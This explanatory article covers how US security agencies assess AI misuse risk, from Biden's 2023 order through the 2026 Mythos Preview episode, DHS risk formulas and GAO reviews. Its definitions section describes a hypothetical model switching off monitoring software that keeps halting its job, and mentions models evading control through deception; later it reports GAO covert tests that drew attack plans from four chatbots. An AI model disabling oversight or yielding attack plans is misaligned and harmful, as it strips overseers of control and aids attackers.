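# Homeland security agencies as evaluators and regulators of AI misuse risk

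## Which agencies are involved and how they came to judge AI

Since 2023, the United States and several other governments have asked security agencies to help judge how dangerous an AI model would be if a terrorist, criminal gang or hostile state used it, for example to make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. The models are mostly large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Scientific and standards bodies did much of the early work, especially the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and computer security guidance. Agencies that normally deal with terrorism, espionage and hacking have since taken on much of the work.

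"Homeland security" is a loose label for these agencies, and it is misleading in the American case. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had a leading role in 2023. At the end of 2026 its role is much smaller, and much of the work falls to two bodies outside the department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the defence department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the US intelligence agencies and advises the president.

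### Basic terms

Security agencies are mainly concerned with misuse risk, the risk that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, a gang might get a model to write the software for an attack on a hospital. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it, even without a malicious user. Suppose a company sets a model to clear up its servers overnight, and the model turns off the monitoring software because the monitor keeps halting the job. The company's staff can then no longer see what its machines are doing.

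An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards work. To test ability, testers might give a model an old web browser with a known flaw and count how often it writes a program that uses the flaw to take over the computer. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as refusals, account suspension, and filters that block answers like the recipe for a nerve agent. Ability and safeguards need separate tests because a very capable model may refuse nearly every dangerous request until a user finds wording that gets around the refusal.

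Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the other tools and information already available. If two groups of students attempt the same laboratory procedure, one with a search engine and the other with a search engine and a model, the uplift is how much further the second group gets. Uplift is harder to measure than a model's score on an exam, but it usually matters more to a security agency, because a model that reproduces a recipe from a textbook adds very little for somebody who owns the textbook.

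### Testing a model, assessing a threat, regulating a company

Talk of agencies "judging" AI tends to run together three jobs that call for different people and different powers.

Testing a model is technical work that requires access to the model, computers to run it on, and staff who can recognize a dangerous answer. The results describe the model but don't show whether anyone would want to use it for harm.

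A threat assessment is a security agency's judgement of who might attack, by what means, how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. An analyst can write one without using the AI model in question. California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC) did something close to this in *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that the company Anthropic announced in April 2026. The bulletin relies on Anthropic's own reports to describe what the model could do. It also dates the model's release to selected partners to April 14, a week after the announcement, which other accounts date to April 7. This small error shows how much such an assessment depends on what others have published.

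In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Joe Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the largest AI models to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until Commerce set better criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. Commerce got the power to require these reports through the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supply for national defence. DHS got no comparable power over developers.

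### Four kinds of agency

The American bodies fall into four groups: homeland security, intelligence and defence, the nuclear weapons laboratories, and science and standards. The table lists their ordinary work because most of them existed long before anyone asked them about AI.

| Body | What it is for | Its usual public | What it brings to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in DHS | Defending civilian networks and infrastructure | Civilian agencies, states, utilities, hospitals | Knowledge of which systems are exposed and who has to repair them |
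| Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, in DHS until 2026 | Preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Border officers, Coast Guard, Secret Service, local responders | Knowledge of how such attacks work and how to detect them |
| Office of Intelligence and Analysis, in DHS | Sharing intelligence on threats inside the country | Police, state officials, companies | Knowledge of plots and of the people behind them |
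| NSA, in the defence department | Signals intelligence and protection of secret networks | The armed forces, the president, other intelligence agencies | Long practice in attacking and defending computers |
| Director of National Intelligence | Coordinating the intelligence agencies | The president and senior officials | A view across all the agencies' reporting |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories, in the Energy Department | Designing and maintaining US nuclear weapons | The Energy and defence departments | Secret weapons knowledge and very large computers |
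| NIST, in the Commerce Department | Measurement and technical standards | Industry, researchers, the public | Methods that outsiders can repeat |
| CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | Testing advanced AI models | AI developers | Staff whose main job is evaluation |

DHS stands apart because its agencies work daily with county governments, water companies and customs officers, most of whom have no security clearance. In March 2024, DHS told Congress that its weapons of mass destruction office supplied training, equipment and technical help to the department's own field agencies, including Customs and Border Protection and the Coast Guard (DHS, 2024). The office was never a laboratory like Los Alamos. Its archived web page, DHS's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, gives its mission as enabling "operational partners" to prevent attacks, and dates its full legal establishment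 to December 21, 2018.

NSA staff break into foreign networks for a living, so they can tell a program that only crashes a computer from one that a spy could use, but few people outside the government can check their conclusions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is valuable because it combines other agencies' reports. That may help more than another test score in answering questions such as which foreign groups are seeking pathogens.

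The nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) matter because checking a model's answers about warhead design requires knowing the correct answers, which are secret by law in the United States. A private developer therefore cannot evaluate its own model on this topic. In the 2023 order, Biden gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to plan tools for evaluating whether models could generate outputs that pose nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats, and also told the Secretary to develop "guardrails" against such outputs.

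NIST and its AI centre, CAISSI, come from a different tradition, that of developing methods for other people to use. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and was called CAISI from June 2025 until autumn 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every leading developer and made no provision for publishing the tests. Standards bodies are usually more open than spy agencies, but that does not determine what happens to a company's confidential model.

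### What the 2023 order gave DHS

DHS became seriously involved in judging AI after Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Several of the order's definitions are still useful, including that of "dual-use foundation models", which are very large general-purpose models with a high level of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition covered both misuse and loss of control. Its examples were models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and models that evade human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

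DHS's own tasks were narrower. They concerned misuse and the protection of infrastructure:

- Within 90 days, and every year after that, the agencies responsible for sectors such as energy had to send the Secretary of Homeland Security an assessment of how AI might expose those sectors to breakdowns, physical attacks or cyberattacks. They worked with CISA's director on risks that cross from one sector to another.
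- Within 180 days the Secretary had to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and then report to the president.
- Within the same 180 days the department had to work NIST's existing guidance on AI risk into the safety guidelines for owners and operators of infrastructure.
- DHS had to run a pilot project, also within 180 days, that used AI to find and repair flaws in civilian government software. The defence department had the same job for national security systems.
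- Once the White House science office had written a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, DHS had 180 days to design a way of stress-testing that screening, with a report every year on the results.
- The Secretary had to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board.

The second of these tasks came closest to judging models. The Secretary was to consult the Energy Department, AI companies, academics and outside evaluators about what models could do, and report which types of model might present such risks. The Secretary also had to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" how developers train, deploy and publish them. DHS could therefore advise the president to regulate, while Commerce had the power to demand reports, NIST was to write test methods, and Energy was to build weapons-related tests. DHS had to turn test results into statements about danger. That is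 a reasonable job for a homeland security department, but it makes DHS depend on other people's tests.

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which had the most relevant knowledge, was at risk of closing when the order came. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023) reported that October that the office's legal authority would expire on December 21 unless Congress acted, and that hundreds of employees might lose their jobs. The White House had given a new and technically difficult subject to staff who did not know whether their office would last the year. The office stayed open through the winter and wrote the assessment of AI and weapons that DHS sent to the president in 2024.

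The AI Safety and Security Board was the most visible of DHS's new creations. Biden's order established it as an advisory committee, with members from companies, universities and government, to advise the Secretary and the operators of critical infrastructure on security, resilience and response to incidents "related to AI usage". Despite its name, it had no authority to test models or block their release. In April 2024 the then Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, named 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. These executives were among the people best placed to advise on AI, but they also ran companies whose products were in question.

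The NSA also became involved under Biden. In October 2024 he signed a national security memorandum on AI that asked the NSA to build up classified testing of models' ability to assist cyberattacks, and the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. The AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, remained the companies' main point of contact.

### Repeal, and a smaller DHS

President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the order's instructions to DHS on AI but left the department's ordinary duties in place, since Congress set those by law.

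The Board lost its members at the same time, through a separate action. Biden's order had based it on a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the Secretary appoint advisory committees, so a Secretary could have chosen to keep it. Instead, the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all current memberships of DHS advisory committees in a memo dated January 20. When Trump later signed his own AI security order, the Congressional Research Service's list of tasks from the order included none for the Board.

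The three DHS offices in the table have since fared differently. Congress closed the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. The department's annual funding law forbids reorganisations that Congress has not approved, so for 2026 the administration asked for an exception that would let it dismantle the whole office. Congress agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026), and the office no longer has a budget line. Its programmes and money went to other parts of DHS. In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a specialist commentary on chemical security, Coyle (2026) thought some of the moves sensible, such as giving the radiation detectors at border crossings to the border agency and training to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. But Coyle objected that the subject is now represented inside the department by a lower-ranking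 official, a civil service coordinator instead of an assistant secretary. Coyle expects a significant loss of influence, which seems right. If a president asked DHS for another study of AI and biological weapons, the department would first have to bring together staff from several agencies to write it.

The Office of Intelligence and Analysis still exists, but the same funding law restricts what it may do. Its staff may not target journalists for intelligence collection for doing their work, and they may not interview an American for intelligence purposes unless they reasonably believe that the person has significant foreign intelligence. The interview rule would apply to an analyst who wanted to question a student in Ohio about what the student had asked a chatbot. The office was still operating in late October 2026, when *DHS leak exposes contact information on intelligence personnel* (DiMolfetta,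 2026) reported that its staff's contact details had been exposed.

CISA also survives, in reduced form. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that over a year the administration had cut the agency's capacity, shifted policy influence to the national cyber director in the White House, and moved some programmes to states and localities. As of May 2026, the agency had not had a Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term, and there was no nominee. By October it was rebuilding, and DiMolfetta's *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026) reported a new strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing what the agency can do.

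### Mythos Preview and the alarm of spring 2026

For more than a year after the repeal, the White House showed little interest in safety rules for AI. One product announcement did a great deal to change that. On April 7, 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, in the same breath, declined to put it on general sale. The company gave the model to a limited group of technology firms under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. (A later model, Mythos 5, has a similar name and is a separate product.)

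Anthropic claimed that its model Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an intruder can use), including some in every major browser and operating system. Some had gone unnoticed for decades, according to the Bloomberg Government editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). The editorial praised Anthropic for withholding the model and briefing the government.

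An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, focused on Mythos's ability to exploit flaws rather than on the number of flaws, which had made headlines. Attackers have historically exploited only about 5 to 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities, and writing a program that reliably exploits one has taken skilled people a good deal of time. Mythos could do that work by itself, potentially within minutes or hours of a discovery. If a shortage of expert labour kept the other 94 or 95 per cent of flaws unused, a model that supplies that labour cheaply puts high-end hacking within reach of many more governments and criminal groups. This is a stronger argument for uplift than one based on the number of flaws alone.

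The headline figure came from Mythos's maker, which had a commercial interest in its reputation as well as a stated interest in caution. Britain's AI safety institute tested the model independently and judged its cyber abilities a "step up" from those of other leading models. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, pointed to sophisticated cyber abilities in models throughout 2025 and a marked jump with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February 2026. IAPS urged policymakers to treat the whole trend as a national security risk. On that reading, the trend was already under way when Washington noticed it in April 2026.

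Hacking may also have caused alarm more readily than biology because it is easy to demonstrate. A sceptical official can ask the maker of a browser whether a flaw is real, and the maker can check and issue a repair. Nobody can settle a claim that AI helps with biological weapons that way. The kind of danger affected which agencies came forward, too. The shocking result concerned computer intrusion, which is the NSA's own field. If it had concerned a pathogen, the government would have needed the expertise of the DHS weapons office, which was closing that same spring.

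The NSA had access to Mythos two months before CISA, the agency that defends civilian infrastructure. Anthropic briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on what the model could do. Axios reported that by April 21 the Commerce centre was said to be testing it and the NSA was using it, while CISA had no access. The NSA was using the model even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Alger (2026), in *US Security Agency Leverages Claude Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist*, traced that dispute to Anthropic's refusal to remove limits on the use of its technology. CISA got access in June, but Defense One (2026) found that the White House had not given the agency clear parameters for using the model.

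States and cities felt the gap most. In a letter of May 7, the Senate Democratic leader, Charles Schumer, asked the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, for a plan by July 1 (Senate Democrats, 2026). Schumer cited researchers' estimates that models of this class would be broadly available within six to twelve months. He asked how DHS would warn local governments of newly found flaws, get repairs to the right owners, and give small jurisdictions somewhere to test their systems. He also complained that in 2025 DHS had suspended funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a round-the-clock service that had warned states and localities of cyberattacks since 2010. As leader of the opposition, Schumer had reason to make the department look unready, but his questions are good ones, and a homeland security department is the right place to send them. The NSA can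 establish that a model breaks into a certain kind of water-plant controller, but it has no staff assigned to warn the plants.

The administration changed course within two months. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement of Mythos had "set off alarm bells across Silicon Valley and Washington". On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which puts the NSA in charge of developing a classified test of models' hacking ability, with CISA as one of several partners.

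The Director of National Intelligence was the last to take a prominent role. On October 4, shortly after AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Trump chose the director, Jay Clayton, to lead a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among the other members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, but names nobody from DHS. The group reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first message to AI companies as an instruction to report incidents. Clayton runs the task force from an office whose then acting chief, Bill Pulte, had announced a 30 per cent staff cut in July, hours before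 the Senate voted on Clayton's appointment (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

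## How a threat assessment treats AI

By the time Biden asked DHS to judge AI, the department had spent years assessing the risk of bombings, hijackings and attacks on ports. Its analysts split such a danger into three parts, estimate each one and multiply them:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

DHS (2010) defined these terms in its risk lexicon, a glossary meant to give the whole department one vocabulary. For a deliberate attack, threat is the likelihood that an adversary attempts it, which analysts estimate from the adversary's intent and capability. Vulnerability is the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds, though computer specialists also use the word for a single software flaw. Consequence is the effect of the attack. Analysts often measure it in deaths and injuries or in money, but the lexicon also allows for psychological harm and damage to an organisation's ability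 to do its job.

A hypothetical water utility faces a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody attempts a serious attack on its computers. An attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, and a successful attack does $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $10 million a year. This is an average, since the utility would lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year.

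Now suppose that attackers gain access to a capable AI model, which raises the yearly chance of an attempt to 3 per cent and the chance of success to 60 per cent. The expected loss is then $18 million. More frequent attempts alone would have raised it to $15 million, and a higher success rate alone to $12 million.

Separating these parts of the risk is useful because AI can affect each one separately. It can increase the number of attempts by explaining an attack to people who could never have planned one, and it can raise the success rate by keeping an experienced gang from making mistakes. Studies of uplift mostly help estimate the success rate, so analysts still need other evidence to work out how many people would try. Defenders can use AI too. If the utility's staff use the same model to repair flaws and cut the attackers' chance of success to 30 per cent, the expected loss falls to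 $9 million, slightly less than before the model existed, even though attempts are more frequent.

### What the critics object to

The practice of calculating risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence is much older than DHS. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress requested, traces it to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. It suits rivers well, where threat is the chance of a given flow of water, vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails, and consequence is the damage to the houses behind it. The council's committee judged DHS's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art because they rested on extensive data and engineers had checked them against real events. For risks other than natural disasters, it found no DHS method of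 risk analysis yet adequate to support decisions.

One difficulty is that terrorist attacks are rare, so there is little data on them. Data on deaths are limited even for floods. The National Research Council noted that only about 20 river floods in the United States since 1900 had killed ten or more people. For terrorism, DHS relied on estimates gathered ad hoc from whichever experts were available. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had halved the weight of threat in some of its grant formulas, from 0.20 to 0.10, to depend less on such guesses.

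Precise numbers can also make guesses look like measurements. DHS staff showed the committee a vulnerability index for part of Chicago, built on made-up data. Better security raised the score from 52.48 to 68.78, which the staff described as a 31.06 per cent decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not tell what had fallen by 31.06 per cent, and pointed out that an error of 20 per cent either way could reverse the order of the two scores. A 2008 review advised DHS not to base decisions on its model of biological terrorism until the department had corrected the model's faults, and two years later the committee thought the corrections too small. The model needed far more expert estimates than anyone's knowledge of biological terrorism could support. Adding AI to such a model means asking the same experts for still more estimates, about a technology with an even shorter record.

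The terms also depend on each other, and multiplying them ignores this. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) lists the failure to adjust for such correlations among the formula's basic faults. The water utility example shows how large the error can be, again with invented figures. Analysts think there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain group has a capable model. With the model, the group has a 4 per cent chance of attacking in a given year and a 90 per cent chance of success. Without it, the group never attacks, and would succeed only 10 per cent of the time if it did. The averages are 2 per cent and 50 per cent, as in the original example, and multiplying them gives the same expected loss of $10 million. The true expected loss is $18 million, because the group attacks only when it has the model. This kind of error is likely with AI, since the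 same tool can make people both more willing to attack and more likely to succeed.

Unlike a flood, an attacker may well find out what the defender is protecting and go elsewhere. DHS's lexicon calls this threat shifting and gives the example of barriers around one of several neighbouring government buildings. Brown and Cox (2011) took the point further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Suppose the defender ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacker picks the middle one. Because of the defender's ranking, the two attacks ranked most likely now have no chance of happening.

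Keeping the ranking secret would stop that, but Brown and Cox give another example where secrecy doesn't help. An attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if the defender did nothing. The defender can spend the whole budget against one attack, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or split it between the two, cutting the toll of either to 200,000. By the standard calculation, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should spend the whole budget against B.

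Suppose, however, that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, in which case the attacker carries it out. Otherwise the attacker switches to A. Defending only against B now saves 540,000 lives on average, and dividing the budget saves 576,000. The probability of attack A has gone from zero to 40 per cent although the defender has learned nothing new. Brown and Cox's example predates chatbots but fits them closely. A good model makes it easier to look into a plan before committing to it, so it could change which attacks are likely without teaching anybody to build a weapon.

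Brown and Cox also argue that better information for attackers may reduce the threat. An uninformed attacker always tries B and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. An attacker who can research both A and B gives up when neither would work, so the chance of an attack falls from 100 to 72 per cent. But all of those attacks succeed, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 per cent.

### What can be said for the formula

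Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who had defended expected loss as "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" and argued that every probability, whether it concerns a terrorist or a pump, depends on what the person estimating it knows at the time. Defenders of the formula have also objected that toy examples don't prove that the alternatives would work on real problems. This is a fair doubt about the alternatives, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that multiplying the three terms gives the right priorities.

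A better defence is that many decisions don't need an exact threat figure. The DHS lexicon describes break-even analysis, in which the analyst works out how likely an attack would have to be for a precaution to pay for itself. In the water utility example, an attempted attack has a 60 per cent chance of success and would cause $1 billion of damage if it succeeded. A precaution that costs $6 million a year and prevents the attack altogether would pay for itself if the yearly chance of an attempt were above 1 per cent. Officials then only have to decide whether they think it is higher. This is probably the most useful form of the method for AI, where nobody can say whether the chance is 2 or 3 per cent.

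As a replacement, Cox prefers a two-level model, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the attacker worst off. The National Research Council likewise recommended game theory and models that update the threat estimate as evidence comes in. These methods properly account for an opponent who thinks, but someone still has to specify what the opponent wants and can do, which is hard for a known terrorist organisation and harder for an unknown person with a chatbot account.

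The Council called the three-way product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, but thought it sensible to treat risk as depending in some way on threat, vulnerability and consequence. It advised DHS to keep using that looser version of the framework while "fully appreciating the complexity" of each term. In other words, the three terms make a good checklist, and an assessment of AI that leaves one out is incomplete.

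### When there is no attacker

If the chance of an attempt is zero, the formula gives zero whatever the other numbers are (0 × 60 per cent × $1 billion = $0). That is right for an attack that nobody wants to carry out, but wrong for loss of control, such as when a model turns off its company's monitoring software, because the damage may be large even though nobody attempts an attack.

For hazards other than deliberate attacks, DHS's lexicon defines threat as the likelihood that the hazard will occur. In a hypothetical case, a system has a 1 per cent chance each year of malfunctioning badly, with a 60 per cent chance that nobody contains the fault and $1 billion of damage if nobody does. The expected loss is $6 million a year. The zero therefore comes from the counterterrorism definition of threat, and analysts can use the other definition instead. It is unclear whether analysts trained to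 look for enemies will do so, and their choice affects how much attention loss of control receives.

### The 2024 report on AI and weapons

DHS's best-known assessment of AI is a report its weapons office wrote for the president on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024), the office concentrated on chemical and biological agents and drew on experts from elsewhere in DHS, the Energy Department, AI companies, universities and outside firms that test models. The office finished the report in late April 2024, but the public saw only a fact sheet until June 21.

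The main finding was that AI lowers the barrier for people who want to develop or use chemical and biological weapons. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) quotes the office as warning that AI could influence "the means, accessibility, or likelihood of a successful CBRN attack". An attacker still needs a laboratory, which is a serious obstacle. The office worried that "cloud labs", which run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, might reduce this obstacle by letting someone make components remotely and perhaps anonymously. Its concerns also went beyond misuse. It thought that AI, combined with gaps in existing rules on biological and chemical security, made dangerous research more likely, including research that was not intended to be dangerous.

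FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that AI companies took varied approaches to safety and had "inconsistent access" to people who understood chemical and biological threats. It also reports that no overarching law governed AI research and that responsibility was spread over many agencies. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, said of the companies, "They're not quite sure exactly how to do that job."

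The recommendations covered most of the path from training data to laboratory bench:

- Keep some sensitive data out of public databases on which developers might train models, for example genetic sequences associated with how dangerous a pathogen is.
- Write a set of test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses".
- Develop a standard framework for outside testing of models before release and for reporting hazards afterwards.
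- Release source code and model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) in a more graduated way, instead of all at once to everybody.
- Make providers of high-risk tools and services check who their customers are, and increase oversight of remotely controlled laboratories.
- Train the people who test models in weapons threats, provided that they pass background checks or get security clearances.
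- Protect people who report weaknesses through "safe harbor" arrangements.

The test questions matter most for evaluation, but they were the vaguest proposal. FedScoop couldn't tell from the report what they would involve. A threshold for dangerous answers would show whether a model gives away information it shouldn't. It wouldn't measure how much the model helps someone in a real laboratory, and the chance of a successful attack depends on that help. The proposals on cloud labs and customer checks are more robust because they would make an attack harder whichever model the attacker used, if any.

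The office also saw benefits, including better disease surveillance, diagnosis and threat detection. Callahan said in a GZERO interview, *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, that AI would lower barriers for "all actors, including malign actors", and that the aim was to balance containing risk with encouraging innovation. As the press described it, the report made a qualitative argument about which way the risk was moving. That was reasonable for six months' work with the evidence of early 2024, but the president couldn't have learned from it whether the risk had doubled or barely changed.

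The recommendations were not binding. A DHS spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would look at how to carry them out through existing coordination groups and White House-led efforts, and would build AI into its regular threat assessments and its purchasing for state and local partners. Now that the order has been rescinded and the office closed, no part of DHS is clearly responsible for the recommendations.

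### The infrastructure assessments

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, read all 17 first-round assessments of AI and critical infrastructure that agencies had sent to DHS under Biden's order. The assessments came from nine departments and agencies and covered 16 sectors, such as energy and water, with a separate assessment for election systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared them with six steps that GAO had drawn from the government's own guidance on risk.

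| Step | Assessments that did it fully | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | 2 did it in part |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| Identify the risks, with their likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 in part, 1 not at all |
| Measure the level of risk | 0 | None combined likelihood with impact |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those ways to particular risks | 0 | 7 in part, 10 not at all |

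The agencies could describe how their sectors used AI and list precautions, but only one of the 17 assessments gave a likelihood for any risk. Without likelihoods, the agencies couldn't rank the risks, and GAO thought this helped explain why so few precautions were matched to specific risks. One assessment, for instance, described a risk to communications networks and, in response, referred to multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable without naming any.

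The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and how fast AI was changing, but DHS was more to blame. Most of the agencies had followed its 2023 guidance and template, in which DHS didn't ask for the likelihood of a risk, the level of risk, or a link between risks and precautions. DHS had defined risk by its likelihood and consequences in its own lexicon thirteen years earlier.

CISA officials gave a more interesting excuse, that there was little historical data on AI in these sectors. This is the rare-events objection again, and it has some force, because a made-up percentage would have been worse than no estimate. But agencies could have ranked risks as more or less likely, or given a wide range and explained it. GAO defined likelihood as the probability that a threat "is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability", which is closer to the chance that an attack succeeds than to the chance that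 anyone tries one. An agency could therefore satisfy the definition without addressing who might attack.

The infrastructure work was broader than a counterterrorism assessment in one respect. CISA gave the agencies three categories of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or running of AI. The third category includes failures that involve no attacker, such as a power station's control system shutting down a healthy generator because its makers trained it badly. An agency that filled in the whole template would have had to consider accidents, even if the formula's first term suggested deliberate attacks.

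DHS improved the template in August 2024. The new version asked agencies to link precautions to particular uses of AI and to include percentages or rankings, but it still didn't fully deal with likelihood. According to CISA officials, a framework that DHS issued that November covered impact but not likelihood. In December, GAO recommended that DHS fill the gaps quickly and send the result to every agency concerned, and DHS agreed.

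According to the latest published evidence, it hasn't yet done so. GAO lists the recommendation as open, and in February 2026 the expected completion date was March 31, 2027, more than two years after the assessments that the new guidance was supposed to improve. DHS told GAO that a review of preparedness policy, which Trump ordered in March 2025, had paused work on an earlier presidential memorandum about infrastructure. The department didn't expect final guidance from that review before June 2026, and agencies would need more time to act on it. The yearly AI assessments lost their legal basis along with Biden's order. A 2021 law still requires the same agencies to assess risks to their sectors, so better guidance would still be useful, but that law doesn't set a yearly deadline for AI.

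### A yearly report on AI and terrorism

In February 2025 August Pfluger, a Texas Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on counterterrorism and intelligence, introduced the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act. According to the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, the bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess the terrorist threat from generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or computer code) every year for five years, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, and to analyse incidents from the previous year in each assessment.

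The duty to study incidents is the best thing in the bill. Analysts can't estimate how often people will attempt something without a record of past attempts, and five years of consistently collected cases would be more useful than five more years of expert opinion. The record would still miss undiscovered plots and would always be a year behind the models. It also wouldn't show what a new model could do for an attacker who hadn't used it yet, so the department would still need someone else's tests.

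The original bill, preserved in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, dealt with threats from "terrorist organizations". The version the House passed, the U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), instead addresses the use of generative AI "for terrorism". The new wording fits the problem better, since a person acting alone may gain more from a chatbot than a group that already has its own engineers and chemists.

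The House Homeland Security Committee approved the bill 21 to 0. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1736, Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) estimated that it would require no direct spending, and so little from annual budgets that the table gives no figure. That would pay for analysts to write a report, but hardly for a programme of experiments. According to LegiScan, the House passed the bill by voice vote on November 19, 2025, and it went to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs the next day.

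The House bill then stopped advancing. Two Republican senators, Rick Scott of Florida and Cynthia Lummis, introduced a Senate version on June 11, 2026, which went to the same committee. As of September 2026, LegiScan showed no further action on it. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them. DHS could write such an assessment without a new law, but the bill would set a deadline and give a future Secretary a reason not to drop the subject.

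Pfluger also asked GAO, in a letter dated March 17, 2026, to review how AI had changed what violent extremists can do, how law enforcement and intelligence agencies had adapted, and how those agencies work with technology companies to stop extremists from using AI. Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* quotes the letter's statement that the challenges "are not well understood". GAO accepted the request but told MeriTalk that the work would have to wait until staff had finished other jobs.

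Much of the letter is about propaganda and recruitment, which relate to intent, whereas recipes and computer code relate to capability. DHS's definition of threat includes both. A model that helps somebody culture a pathogen adds capability. Large amounts of cheap, tailored propaganda may increase the number of people who want to attack, and no test of a model's scientific knowledge would detect that. GAO's review could therefore be useful if it gathers evidence on intent. GAO's covert test, which it ran without the knowledge of the organisation being tested, is separate from that review.

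## Covert tests and demonstrations of terrorist misuse

In a covert test, the testers don't tell an organisation that they are testing it. A familiar example is airport screening, where an undercover investigator joins the queue with a mock bomb in a suitcase to see whether the screeners find it. Screeners who knew about the test would search more carefully than usual, so the result wouldn't show how well they normally perform.

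In spring 2026, GAO used this method on four popular chatbots and obtained plans for terrorist attacks from all of them. That April, a research centre that DHS funds showed members of the House how readily some AI models help with such plans. Both the tests and the demonstration alarmed Congress, but neither measured uplift. A randomised trial in a biology laboratory did measure it, and the result was far less alarming.

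### From airports to chatbots

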